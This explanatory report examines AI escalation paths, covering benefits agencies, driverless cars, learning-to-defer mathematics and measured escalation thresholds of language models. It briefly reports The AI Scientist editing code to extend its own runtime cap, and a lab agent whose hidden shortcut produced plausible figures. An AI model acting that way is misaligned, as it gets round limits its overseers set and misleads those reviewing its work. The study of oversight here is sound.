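# What Happens to Oversight When AI Systems Can No Longer Hand Decisions to a Human

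## What an escalation path is and how it can be removed

Many AI systems that make decisions or carry out tasks can stop and pass a case to a person. An **escalation path** is the whole route by which a case gets from the system to a person who can decide it, including that person. Companies and public agencies often point to such paths when they explain how they keep AI under control, saying that the machine does the routine work and people take the cases it cannot safely finish. But people cost money and answer slowly, and some of them approve whatever the machine puts in front of them, so the value of the person at the end of the path needs proof, like that of any other safeguard.

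Suppose a benefits office runs a system that approves or refuses claims for unemployment support. It settles most claims in seconds. One claimant gives the end of March as her last day at work, but the tax register shows a payment from her employer in May. She may have made a mistake, or she may be working while she claims. The system estimates that it has a 60 per cent chance of deciding correctly, so it places the claim in a caseworker's queue instead of deciding. The caseworker rings the employer, learns that the May payment was holiday pay, and approves the claim.

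That transfer is a **handoff**, one use of the escalation path. The caseworker and her colleagues are the office's **human fallback**, the people who take over cases the system does not finish, regardless of who starts the transfer.

Finland runs a real system of this general kind. The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), an official decision, brought it into use. The centre is a government agency that handles the employment statements on which unemployment benefit depends, and a computer now issues some of them without an official reading them first. The agency's rules set out when a matter leaves the automatic process and goes to an official. One possible trigger is the woman's exact problem, a mismatch between what the jobseeker declared and what the authorities already have on record.

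### Deferral, abstention and calibration

In machine learning, **deferral** means giving a case to an expert instead of predicting the answer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem of learning to defer in 2018. They included the human expert's decisions in the cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. A system trained this way accounts for how good the caseworker's decisions are as well as its own predictions, so it may keep a hard claim that the caseworker would find even harder.

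**Abstention** is weaker because the system only declines to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. If the benefits system marks the woman's claim "undecided" and nobody is assigned to review undecided claims, the system has abstained, but she still has no decision on her claim.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, describe a simple model of the choice to hand off a decision. The system makes a prediction, estimates the chance that it is right, and escalates to a person if the estimate falls below a set level, the **escalation threshold**. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be compared with the value of the person's time. They also observe that an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks in several steps) makes this choice every time it acts. For example, an agent that changes a record without asking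 a person has chosen not to escalate.

Whether the system hands off the right cases depends on how well it estimates its chance of being right. **Calibration** is how closely that estimate matches how often the system is right. If the benefits system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims to which it gives a 90 per cent chance of being right will be decided correctly. If only seven in ten are, and the threshold is 85 per cent, the system keeps a whole class of claims that it should have passed to a caseworker. Each of these is a **missed handoff**. An underconfident system takes up the caseworker's time with **needless handoffs**, which are cases that it could have handled correctly.

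A missed handoff is harder to notice than a needless one, because a person sees the needless handoff, while the missed one goes out like any other decision. Official statistics can also hide missed handoffs. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the main error rate for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, covers overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people who were refused, who are counted in a separate measure. A state could therefore improve its main error rate while eligible families go without assistance.

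Checking results does not always help either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the figures looked correct, and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. It is arguable whether the agent should have stopped to ask, but nobody could have raised that question from the figures alone.

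### Who starts a handoff

In the benefits office, the system started the transfer because its confidence estimate was low. Driverless cars work similarly. Philip Koopman, an expert on their safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program them to stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. This kind of handoff depends on how well the system's confidence is calibrated, because a system that is wrong but highly confident will not start a transfer.

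A rule needs no such self-assessment. The office could require that every claim with conflicting dates go to a caseworker, however confident the system is. The KEHA Centre uses only fixed rules in its decisions, with no machine learning. *Automated decision-making*, from the Legal Register Centre, another Finnish agency, states the general principle that a matter goes to a human if it fails the conditions for automation.

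Whether an incomplete application reaches a person depends largely on how the rule is written. The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) transfers such applications to a specialist, according to its *Automated decision*. At Kela, the national benefits agency, the computer refuses an application for social assistance without involving a person if the applicant has sent no bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automatic processing.

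The trigger may also be a monitor, a second program that checks for problems. Michigan's MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules to flag likely errors in food-benefit cases before approval. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a British trial in which a model picks benefit claims for review. Officials in both places say that staff make the decisions, but the model still influences which claims are reviewed. Blake notes that Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly.

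The last way a case can reach a human is through the person it concerns. If the system refuses the woman's claim, she can insist that somebody look at it. This can catch an error that the system's estimate and the office's rules both let through, though usually after the decision has done some harm. The process can also be less direct than it sounds. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions, and Finland provides it through appeals. But jobseekers cannot appeal against an employment statement itself. They have to ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for the payment decision based on it and appeal against that.

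### Four kinds of removal

An office can lose its escalation path even if it keeps all its caseworkers. The simplest way to remove the path is to give the system no way to ask a caseworker. If a designer allows only two outputs, approve and refuse, the system has to pick one for the woman with the May payment. A rule or an angry letter may still bring her claim to a caseworker, but the system's low estimate will no longer do so.

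In other cases the escalation path exists, but nobody answers in time. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

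According to a report by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, on a later city hearing about the same night, at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so emergency crews had to wait to reach a person at the company. Koopman concluded that the company's operational management had failed, not the cars' software.

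A system that stops when it cannot reach a person **fails closed**. This is often the safe choice, but a stationary car can block an ambulance, and a claim waiting in a queue can leave somebody without income. People can also be unreachable for ordinary reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that the person on duty may be in the toilet when the system needs an answer.

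A third kind of removal is harder to notice because the system still asks and gets a prompt reply, but the reply comes from another model. A model that allows or blocks another model's actions in place of a person is an **automated approver**. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) sets out a policy for a hierarchy of language-model agents, in which a junior agent can pass its task to a senior one. The junior escalates more readily when the senior is reliable, when errors are serious and when asking uses few resources. The policy does not require the senior to be a person, and perhaps it should not if accuracy is all that matters. But a second model may share the blind spots of the model it checks, and a tribunal cannot hold it accountable for a refusal. A human approver is not always better, since a caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading adds very little.

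Claimants can also lose the ability to reach a human. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes this problem in American public benefits, where clarifying a confusing notice can take several trips to an office, or hours on the telephone with no assurance of reaching a person. Chatbots make matters worse when agencies rely on them to cut staff, because fewer people are left to sort out the problems the chatbots cause.

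Even a formal hearing may not restore the path to a human who can decide the case. Claimants are generally entitled to a hearing before a human officer, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban find that these officers often defer to the algorithm, or have nothing else to apply because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria.

These removals often happen together. For example, cutting the number of caseworkers lengthens both the queue of claims that the system passes on and the queue of claimants on the telephone. Officials tend to give narrower assurances. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said AI would not replace human processors. Democrats were worried about staffing levels, and one, Representative Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported that the claims technology was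 producing incorrect information. The officials could keep their promise and still have too few processors to catch the errors.

### What a working path supplies

There is a strong case against paying for escalation paths. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that a system that escalates everything saves no labour, and Passi and Singh say much the same of agents whose users must review every action. In Michigan, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is less than nine dollars a review, before subtracting the cost of the time staff spent on the flags.

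Spending money on human oversight also doesn't reliably make the people doing it attentive. Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude that humans in the loop are often ineffective. Some approve decisions without checking them, some defer too much to the machine (automation bias), and some lose the skill to do the job unaided because they so seldom do it. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than poor ones, because long runs of success make people complacent.

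Policymakers rarely say what they want the person overseeing an AI system to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine possible reasons for including a person, among them correcting errors and stopping the system in an emergency. They argue that without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether the person is helping. For escalation paths, five functions seem to matter most, and each is a claim that evidence could disprove.

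The most obvious function of an escalation path is to check a single action. For example, a caseworker looks at a refusal the system was about to issue and stops it. Researchers could test whether this helps by comparing decisions that people reviewed with similar decisions that nobody reviewed. There is already some reason to doubt it, because Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which people who had an algorithm's advice did not necessarily decide better than people deciding alone.

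A person can also supply missing information. The caseworker in the example did not out-think the system. She made a telephone call. Finnish law allows for this division of labour, since an official may examine only the facts that need individual judgement and leave the computer to finish the case. I would expect this function to hold up better than the check does, 

because a caseworker who judges the machine's reasoning badly can still bring it a fact. Some questions depend on such facts almost entirely, for instance whether a claimant needs a service or meant to deceive.

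Handoffs leave a record of where the system fails. If the system hands off ten holiday-pay claims in a month, the office can see which rule to fix. The record doesn't include cases the system should have handed off but didn't. For at least five years after a case closes, the KEHA Centre keeps a record of which rules resolved it and at which stages an official took part. Such records are useful only if people can read them. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

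Somebody also has to answer for the decision. A Michigan spokesperson told Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." That responsibility helps a claimant if the specialist had the time to review the case and the authority to disagree. Otherwise the specialist is what Passi and Singh, using Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase, call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for harm they had little power to prevent.

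Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating. A fair test of answerability is whether the person held responsible could have changed the outcome.

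The last function of a handoff is to give the system a permitted alternative to forcing a result. If the benefits system must close every claim by Friday and has no way to pass one on, it may settle on whichever date lets it close the file. Passi and Singh recount a case from the testing of The AI Scientist, a research system made by Sakana AI. Users could cap an experiment's running time, and any run that exceeded the cap was supposed to stop and report. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. It had a permitted alternative and did not take it, so providing one may not be enough.

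## The mathematics of deferring to a person

In the 1950s C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise written characters. Such a machine could guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it unread. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the study of deferral to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which examined the trade-off between misreading characters and rejecting them.

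Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states that if the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, that probability must be at least 90 per cent.

Chow's machine only abstains, since the rule is silent on who reads the rejected letter. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same rule for a system with a person behind it. Let p be the system's chance of being right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the cost of the labour that a handoff takes up. If the system decides, it expects to pay (1 − p) × c_w, because it pays only when it is wrong. If it hands off, it pays c_l every time and nothing more, on the assumption that the person is always right. Handing off is therefore cheaper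 when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the escalation threshold. The threshold is 75 per cent if an error is four times as bad as a handoff, and 98 per cent if it is fifty times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is zero and the system should never escalate.

This assumes that the system's estimate of p is correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. A system that overstates its chances by ten points and aims at a threshold of 75 per cent is in effect using 65. The thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured in real language models varied widely, with no clear relation to the models' size. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that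 Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class of data.

### A thousand claims

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims. A handoff counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrong decision as a loss of 4, so the threshold is 75 per cent. The system has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 800 routine claims and a 55 per cent chance on the other 200, and it estimates both correctly. It keeps the 800 and hands off the 200.

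The system makes 40 errors on the 800 cases it decides itself, and these cost 160. The 200 handoffs cost another 200, and we assume for now that the caseworkers make no errors. The total cost is 360.

Without the caseworkers, the system still makes its 40 errors on the routine claims and makes another 90 on the harder ones. These 130 errors cost 520. Total cost rises by 44 per cent, and the number of wrong decisions more than triples. A manager who looks only at the staff budget will see a saving of 200.

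Removing the caseworkers would break even if the cost of each handoff, c_l, rose to 1.8. The office's total cost with caseworkers is 160 + 200 × c_l, which would then equal the 520 it incurs without them. The derivation gives the same threshold, because a harder claim that the system decides itself costs 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 on average. If handoffs cost more than that, the office should take the caseworkers off the harder claims, even though they are always right.

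In this example, a bias of less than 20 points in either direction doesn't change which claims the system hands off. If the system overstates its chances by 20 points or more, the harder claims appear to reach the threshold, so it keeps every claim and the office pays for caseworkers who receive none. If it understates its chances by more than 20 points, it hands off all 1,000 claims at a cost of 1,000, nearly twice what the office would pay with no caseworkers.

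### When the person errs too

Let q be the person's chance of being right on a case the system hands off. A handoff now costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the rule becomes

p < q − c_l/c_w.

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) gives the same condition as a margin: with a deferral cost, the best system defers only when the expert is more accurate than the classifier by at least that cost. (A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse".)

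If the caseworkers err on 10 per cent of the claims that reach them, the threshold falls from 75 per cent to 65 per cent. The system still hands off the 200 harder claims, but the caseworkers get 20 of them wrong, which raises the total cost by 80 to 440 and the number of errors to 60. That is still below the cost of 520 without handoffs, though removing them now breaks even at a handoff cost of 1.4.

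At the original price of 1, the caseworkers need to be right on 80 per cent of the harder claims to be worth consulting. This standard is demanding because q is their accuracy on the claims the system found hard, which may well be hard for people too. An office that found its staff 95 per cent accurate on ordinary claims would still not know whether they met it.

The caseworker from the first section clicks "approve" without reading. If "approve" means accepting whatever the system proposes, q is 0.55. The office pays for 200 handoffs and still gets all 130 errors, at a total cost of 720, which on these figures is worse than having no reviewer.

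The system may have a third option, which is to decline a case and leave it undecided. If declining carries a loss of r, the system should choose the option with the smallest expected loss: (1 − p) × c_w for deciding, c_l + (1 − q) × c_w for handing off, or r for declining. With no caseworkers, it should decline the harder claims whenever r is below 1.8. At r = 1.5 the total is 460, so a system that fails closed recovers part of what the office lost by removing people.

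| What happens to the 200 harder claims | Total cost | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker who is always right decides | 360 | 40 |
| A caseworker who errs on 10 per cent decides | 440 | 60 |
| The system declines them, at 1.5 each | 460 | 40, and 200 claims undecided |
| The system decides | 520 | 130 |
| A caseworker accepts whatever the system proposes | 720 | 130 |

Declining can even work better than deferring to a fallible reviewer. At r = 1.2 the total is 400, against 440 with the caseworkers who err on one claim in ten. But the claimant bears most of the harm from an undecided claim, so an office that counts only its own spending will set r too low. If r is below 0.2, a system that follows the formula will decline the routine claims as well.

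### Learning when to defer

The office in the example knew p and q, but a real system has to learn them from records. Earlier work on rejection left out q. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) added it in *Predict Responsibly* (a 2018 conference paper), so a system trained their way may keep a doubtful case if the person would do even worse on it. They prove that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person who receives the rejected items has the same expected loss on every one.

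The quantity to make small is the **deferral loss**, which counts the errors of the system and the person together. For one case, let r be 1 if the system hands off and 0 if it decides. Then

deferral loss = (1 − r) × (1 if the system is wrong) + r × (1 if the person is wrong).

Averaged over all cases, this is the pair's error rate, and an extra term can add a penalty for each handoff. Training must find both the classifier, which gives an answer, and the **rejector**, which chooses r. Mozannar and Sontag show that the best possible rejector hands off exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. This is the rule above with the handoff penalty set to zero.

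Even when the best rule is known in principle, a system still has to be trained to follow it. To train a neural network, a program calculates how the loss would change if each internal weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss is a count of errors, so a slight change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and the calculation gives no direction in which to move them. The count drops suddenly when a case changes from wrong to right.

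In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study the simplest kind of classifier and rejector, each of which divides the cases with a single flat boundary. They prove that even when some such pair would make no errors alongside the person, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does appreciably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are different, as most specialists believe. The paper also provides an exact search method that works on data sets of moderate size.

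Everybody else uses a **surrogate loss**, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss during training. Mozannar and Sontag's treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a score to each answer and to "defer", then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For each training case,

surrogate loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − (1 if the person was right) × log(share of "defer").

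The first term always raises the share of the correct answer. The second raises the share of "defer", but only on cases the person got right.

On one of the harder claims, the better answer has a 55 per cent chance of being correct, the other has a 45 per cent chance, and the caseworker is right 90 per cent of the time. These three numbers add up to 1.9, and the shares that minimise the surrogate are each number divided by that sum: 0.29, 0.24 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system hands the claim to the caseworker. On a routine claim the shares are 0.50, 0.03 and 0.47, so the system narrowly keeps it. In both cases, minimising the smooth surrogate leads to the same decision as minimising the error count.

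A badly chosen surrogate loss can unintentionally train a system never to hand cases to a person. Mozannar and Sontag saw this when they tested their own implementation of an earlier method by Madras and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier's loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so the system learned to keep every case.

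### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is **consistent** if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, the first such result for deferral with more than two categories. The guarantee applies only when training can choose among all possible functions (strictly, all measurable ones), and no actual network can represent all of them.

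The gap matters in practice. Mozannar and colleagues generated data that a pair of linear models could fit perfectly, but the earlier methods, including the consistent ones, failed to get near zero error. They proposed a surrogate with a different property, **realizable consistency**, which means that minimising the surrogate finds a pair of models with no errors if the family in use contains one. They could not establish whether the surrogate was also consistent in the original sense.

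Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, report that later work settled the question for a single expert, and they extend the answer to several. They prove that one loss in their family has both properties and a third, a bound on how far the deferral loss can be from the best achievable, given how far the surrogate is from its minimum. Such bounds hold at every stage of training, so they are more informative than a guarantee that holds only in the limit, though they can be loose. For example, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, prove a bound for their own loss of √2 times the square root of the surrogate's excess over its minimum. To guarantee an error rate within two percentage points of the best, training would have to bring that surrogate within 0.0002 of its minimum.

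Adding experts creates new problems. The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds a "defer" option for each expert and a reward for each expert who was right. Montreuil and colleagues show that every correct expert then enlarges the training update, and that listing the same expert twice changes the shares the network learns but not the best decision. One proposed correction rewards only one correct expert per case, which lowers the scores of the others who were right. In a synthetic test, it never chose a rare specialist when another expert was also right. Montreuil and colleagues' alternative estimates each expert's reliability separately from the answer, and it chose the specialist 99.4 per cent of the time on the same test.

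All of these losses are consistent or close to it. Consistency is a long-run property of the joint decision. It does not determine how good the classifier will be on its own, which is what matters once the experts have gone.

### Experts who are scarce, tired or new

The basic theory assumes one expert who is always available and always equally good. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that it ignores limits on how many cases people can review. In their running example, fraud detection in online shops, human analysts can review perhaps 5 per cent of purchases. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a standard deferral method will send that person every case, but it would be more sensible to reserve them for the cases others would get wrong.

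Mozannar and colleagues handle a simpler version that caps the share of cases the system may hand off. Suppose the example's infallible caseworkers can take only 100 of the 200 harder claims. The total cost is then 440, with 85 errors. That is the same cost as with a full staff who err on one claim in ten, but with 25 more wrong decisions. An office that compared the two only by cost would be indifferent between them.

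People's performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. If the accuracy of the office's fallible caseworkers fell by as much, it would drop from 90 per cent to 79, just below the level at which consulting them is worthwhile.

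Their method feeds the expert's recent record into the rejector, so that the system keeps more cases as the expert tires. In simulations based on the accuracy curves of three real image annotators, it raised the combined accuracy of expert and system by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although for one of the three the sample was too small to be sure of any gain. They also warn that a system that takes over when it judges people unreliable reduces oversight and may itself be wrong.

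Sometimes the person on duty was not among the experts in the system's training data. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) gives the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage, and develops a rejector that can adapt to such a person. The method requires the newcomer to come from the same population as the experts in the training data, and a hurriedly hired agency worker might not. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) relaxes the assumptions further. In its hardest experiments, the set of available experts changes over time, and their skill drifts anywhere between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

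An office that loses half its staff might lower the threshold so that fewer cases reach the people who are left. This is easy with a reliable confidence score but riskier with a learned rejector, judging by *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), which compares the two approaches on images. The learned rejectors at first deferred the right images, but they deteriorated once they deferred more than about 15 per cent in one case and 40 per cent in the other. A small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything. Most of the methods based on the classifier's own uncertainty improved steadily as they deferred more.

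### Losing the person after joint training

The analysis so far has assumed that the system stays as accurate after the caseworkers are removed, which may be too optimistic. When the classifier and the rejector are trained together, the classifier can become more accurate on the cases it will keep at the expense of those the person will handle. This is much of the appeal of joint training, but it also means the system may be least accurate on the cases it has to take over when the person leaves.

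Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which a classifier should ignore the cases its expert handles well. The data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier cannot fit both groups, so one trained alone ends up fitting both poorly. One trained with the expert should fit only the smaller group. In 200 similar simulated trials, their method beat training the classifier separately by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only at the setting that gave the classifier no reward for fitting cases the expert got right.

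Leitão and colleagues argue that specialisation, by design, makes the classifier useless on the cases it is likely to defer, so if the fraud analysts become unavailable, the system cannot decide those cases at all. They do not test this claim with an experiment. Mozannar and colleagues concede that their own surrogate loss may leave the classifier with high error on deferred cases, because it does not penalise the classifier for failing to learn the answer when the person is right.

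The damage is avoidable in theory. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a system that minimizes Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss also classifies every case as well as possible, including the cases it defers. The neglect of deferred cases comes from limited models, limited data and the details of the loss, so its severity has to be measured.

Montreuil and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 jointly with simulated experts, then tested the classifier with deferral switched off. A classifier trained alone was right on 90.8 per cent of images. With 32 experts in training, accuracy fell to 87.2 per cent under the extension of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, to 84.4 and 68.0 per cent under two other joint losses, and to 10.5 per cent under a fourth, about what random guessing achieves with ten categories. Their own loss, which keeps the two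 estimates separate, matched the classifier trained alone at 90.8 per cent. These are averages over all test images, so accuracy could have fallen further on the images that the system used to defer.

The damage was much smaller in a second experiment, which used real human answers and a pretrained network in which only the last layer could change. Nearly all the joint methods produced a classifier within half a percentage point of the one trained alone, which was about 89 per cent accurate. The classifier and the people together reached about 96 per cent, so removing the people would have lowered accuracy by about seven points, roughly what the threshold formula predicts.

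The exception was again the loss that had fallen to the level of guessing. With people available, the classifier and the people together were right on about 95 per cent of images, only slightly behind the other methods, but the classifier alone was right on between 6 and 8 per cent. Mao and colleagues had proved all three guarantees for this loss, but the guarantees cover the joint decision, and a system that passes nearly everything to good experts can make good joint decisions with a worthless classifier. A company that monitored only the joint accuracy would have had no warning that the classifier performed so badly on its own.

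In the benefits example, this could double the penalty for removing the caseworkers. Suppose each claim has several possible outcomes, and joint training has left the system with a 35 per cent chance of being right on the harder claims instead of 55. While infallible caseworkers handle those claims, the cost is still 360 and nobody notices the difference. After their removal, the system makes 170 errors at a cost of 680, so the penalty is 320 instead of 160. The threshold formula is still correct, but anyone who put 55 per cent into it, perhaps from a test of a classifier trained alone, would badly underestimate the harm.

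Joint training can also increase the number of cases that depend on people. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, with simulated annotators who were right about 95 per cent of the time, the best jointly trained system handed off 48 per cent of images, compared with about 21 per cent for the system with separate training. The extra handoffs raised accuracy by 1.2 points. The experiment put no penalty on handoffs, and a realistic penalty would presumably have reduced them, but an organisation that later cut its reviewers would have had more than twice as many cases to handle without them as it would with separate training.

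There are several ways to protect the classifier. Madras and colleagues suggest blocking the rejector's training signal from reaching the classifier, so that it remains a good predictor by itself. Mozannar and colleagues add a term that rewards the classifier for fitting every case, but this loses the realizable guarantee. Leitão and colleagues prefer to train the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. In the comparison in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), this order also lets the classifier learn from all the records, while joint training to defer uses only those that include an expert's answer.

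Training the classifier and the rejector separately may reduce accuracy only slightly. On a benchmark of clothing images, Montreuil and colleagues found that training separate networks in two stages was as accurate, to within a tenth of a point, as training the same networks together. Letting the classifier and the rejector share a network added about 0.4 points. The loss from separate training can be larger when data is scarce. With only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70 per cent accuracy, against 62 for separate training. For an organisation that cannot promise to keep its reviewers, having a classifier that works alone seems worth losing a fraction of a point, and perhaps more.

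### When the verdicts stop

These formulas all require knowing how often the system is right, which has to be measured on cases with reliable answers. Often the decision itself determines which cases have them. A shop learns that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through, and a bank learns that a borrower would default only if it made the loan. Leitão and colleagues call this the problem of **selective labels**, a term they take from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

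Handoffs create the same kind of selection. In the benefits office, people decide the 200 claims the system hands off and none of the 800 it keeps. If the office stores the system's tentative answer beside the caseworker's decision, it can check the system's accuracy on the harder claims. If that accuracy slips from 55 per cent to 40, perhaps because employers have started to report holiday pay in a new way, the number of matching answers in a batch of 200 should fall from about 110 to about 80. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 7, so a single batch is enough to signal a problem.

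The same records would not show a decline in accuracy on the routine claims. If that accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, errors would rise from 40 to 120 per thousand claims, and none would reach a caseworker unless the system's confidence also fell.

When handoffs end, the office loses that view as well. It can still log the system's confidence, but it can no longer tell whether that confidence is justified. Some errors will come back as appeals and complaints, but only from people who know that something went wrong and have the means to pursue it. In the example, removing the caseworkers immediately adds 90 errors per thousand claims and cuts off the evidence that would show whether that number was growing.

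Statisticians can often correct for a biased selection of records by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, use this technique where training reveals only some of the information that experts could have received. It works if every item had a known, nonzero chance of being observed, and they show that the estimates become noisier as that chance falls. The same reasoning applies to human verdicts. If people review one routine claim in fifty at random, the office can estimate its errors on routine claims, with some noise, but it can't do this if they review none, because it has no verdicts to weight.

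A human verdict can be wrong, and Mozannar and colleagues record it separately from the correct answer in their data. The correct reading of a chest X-ray might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert in the model is a single radiologist who was not part of that consensus. An office that treats each caseworker's decision as correct will overrate the system if the caseworkers tend to agree with it. Its records would then show high accuracy even in the rubber-stamp arrangement that cost 720.

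The lack of verdicts also makes removal hard to reverse. Mou and colleagues point out that a system which receives an expert's results only on deferred cases, and has almost stopped deferring, cannot detect when the expert's performance recovers. They suggest that it defer occasionally to check. An office that had ended handoffs altogether and wanted them back would have this problem on a larger scale. A system needs human answers on a broad range of cases to learn when to defer. Leitão and colleagues observe that even a working deferral system does not collect them, because people see only the cases where its confidence was low. After removal, the office would not collect even those, and its old answers would come from caseworkers who may have left and concern kinds of claims that people no longer make.

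## Do language models escalate at the right point in single decisions?

The formulas for deferral require someone to choose a threshold, but a language model has no setting for one. Whether an agent built on a language model acts or asks depends on tendencies learned in training, and the company that deploys it may not know how likely the model has to be right before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these tendencies in eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

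The cases came from four large collections of recorded decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated more highly. A prediction counts as right if it matches the record, so the person who receives an escalated case is right by definition, like the infallible caseworkers in the benefits example.

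Each case took two turns of one conversation. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in a sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human.

A model that escalates often may be cautious, or it may doubt its own predictions. To tell these apart, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added an accuracy signal to the prompt. For example, a loan case might come with a note that, according to a decision tree (a simple set of branching rules fitted to the data), lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then has less need of its own estimate, so how often it escalates mostly reflects its threshold. They ran 250 cases per condition and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. A straight line through the points gives the model's **implicit threshold**, the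 accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

| Family | Readier to act | Readier to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | Qwen3.5-397B, 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% | Llama 3.3 70B, over 100% |

A low figure means the model acts readily, since it escalates only when accuracy falls below that level. (The paper's introduction describes this the other way round, but its definitions and results are clear.) The larger of the two GPT-5 models acts more readily than the smaller one, while the opposite is true in the Qwen family.

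A threshold of 53 per cent would be right under the threshold formula if an error were about twice as bad as a handoff, and 91 per cent would be right if it were eleven times as bad. The two GPT-5 models therefore behaved as if the same mistakes were much worse for one than for the other, although no prompt had said how bad a mistake was. The formula cannot give a threshold over 100 per cent, however bad an error is. Such a threshold means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right.

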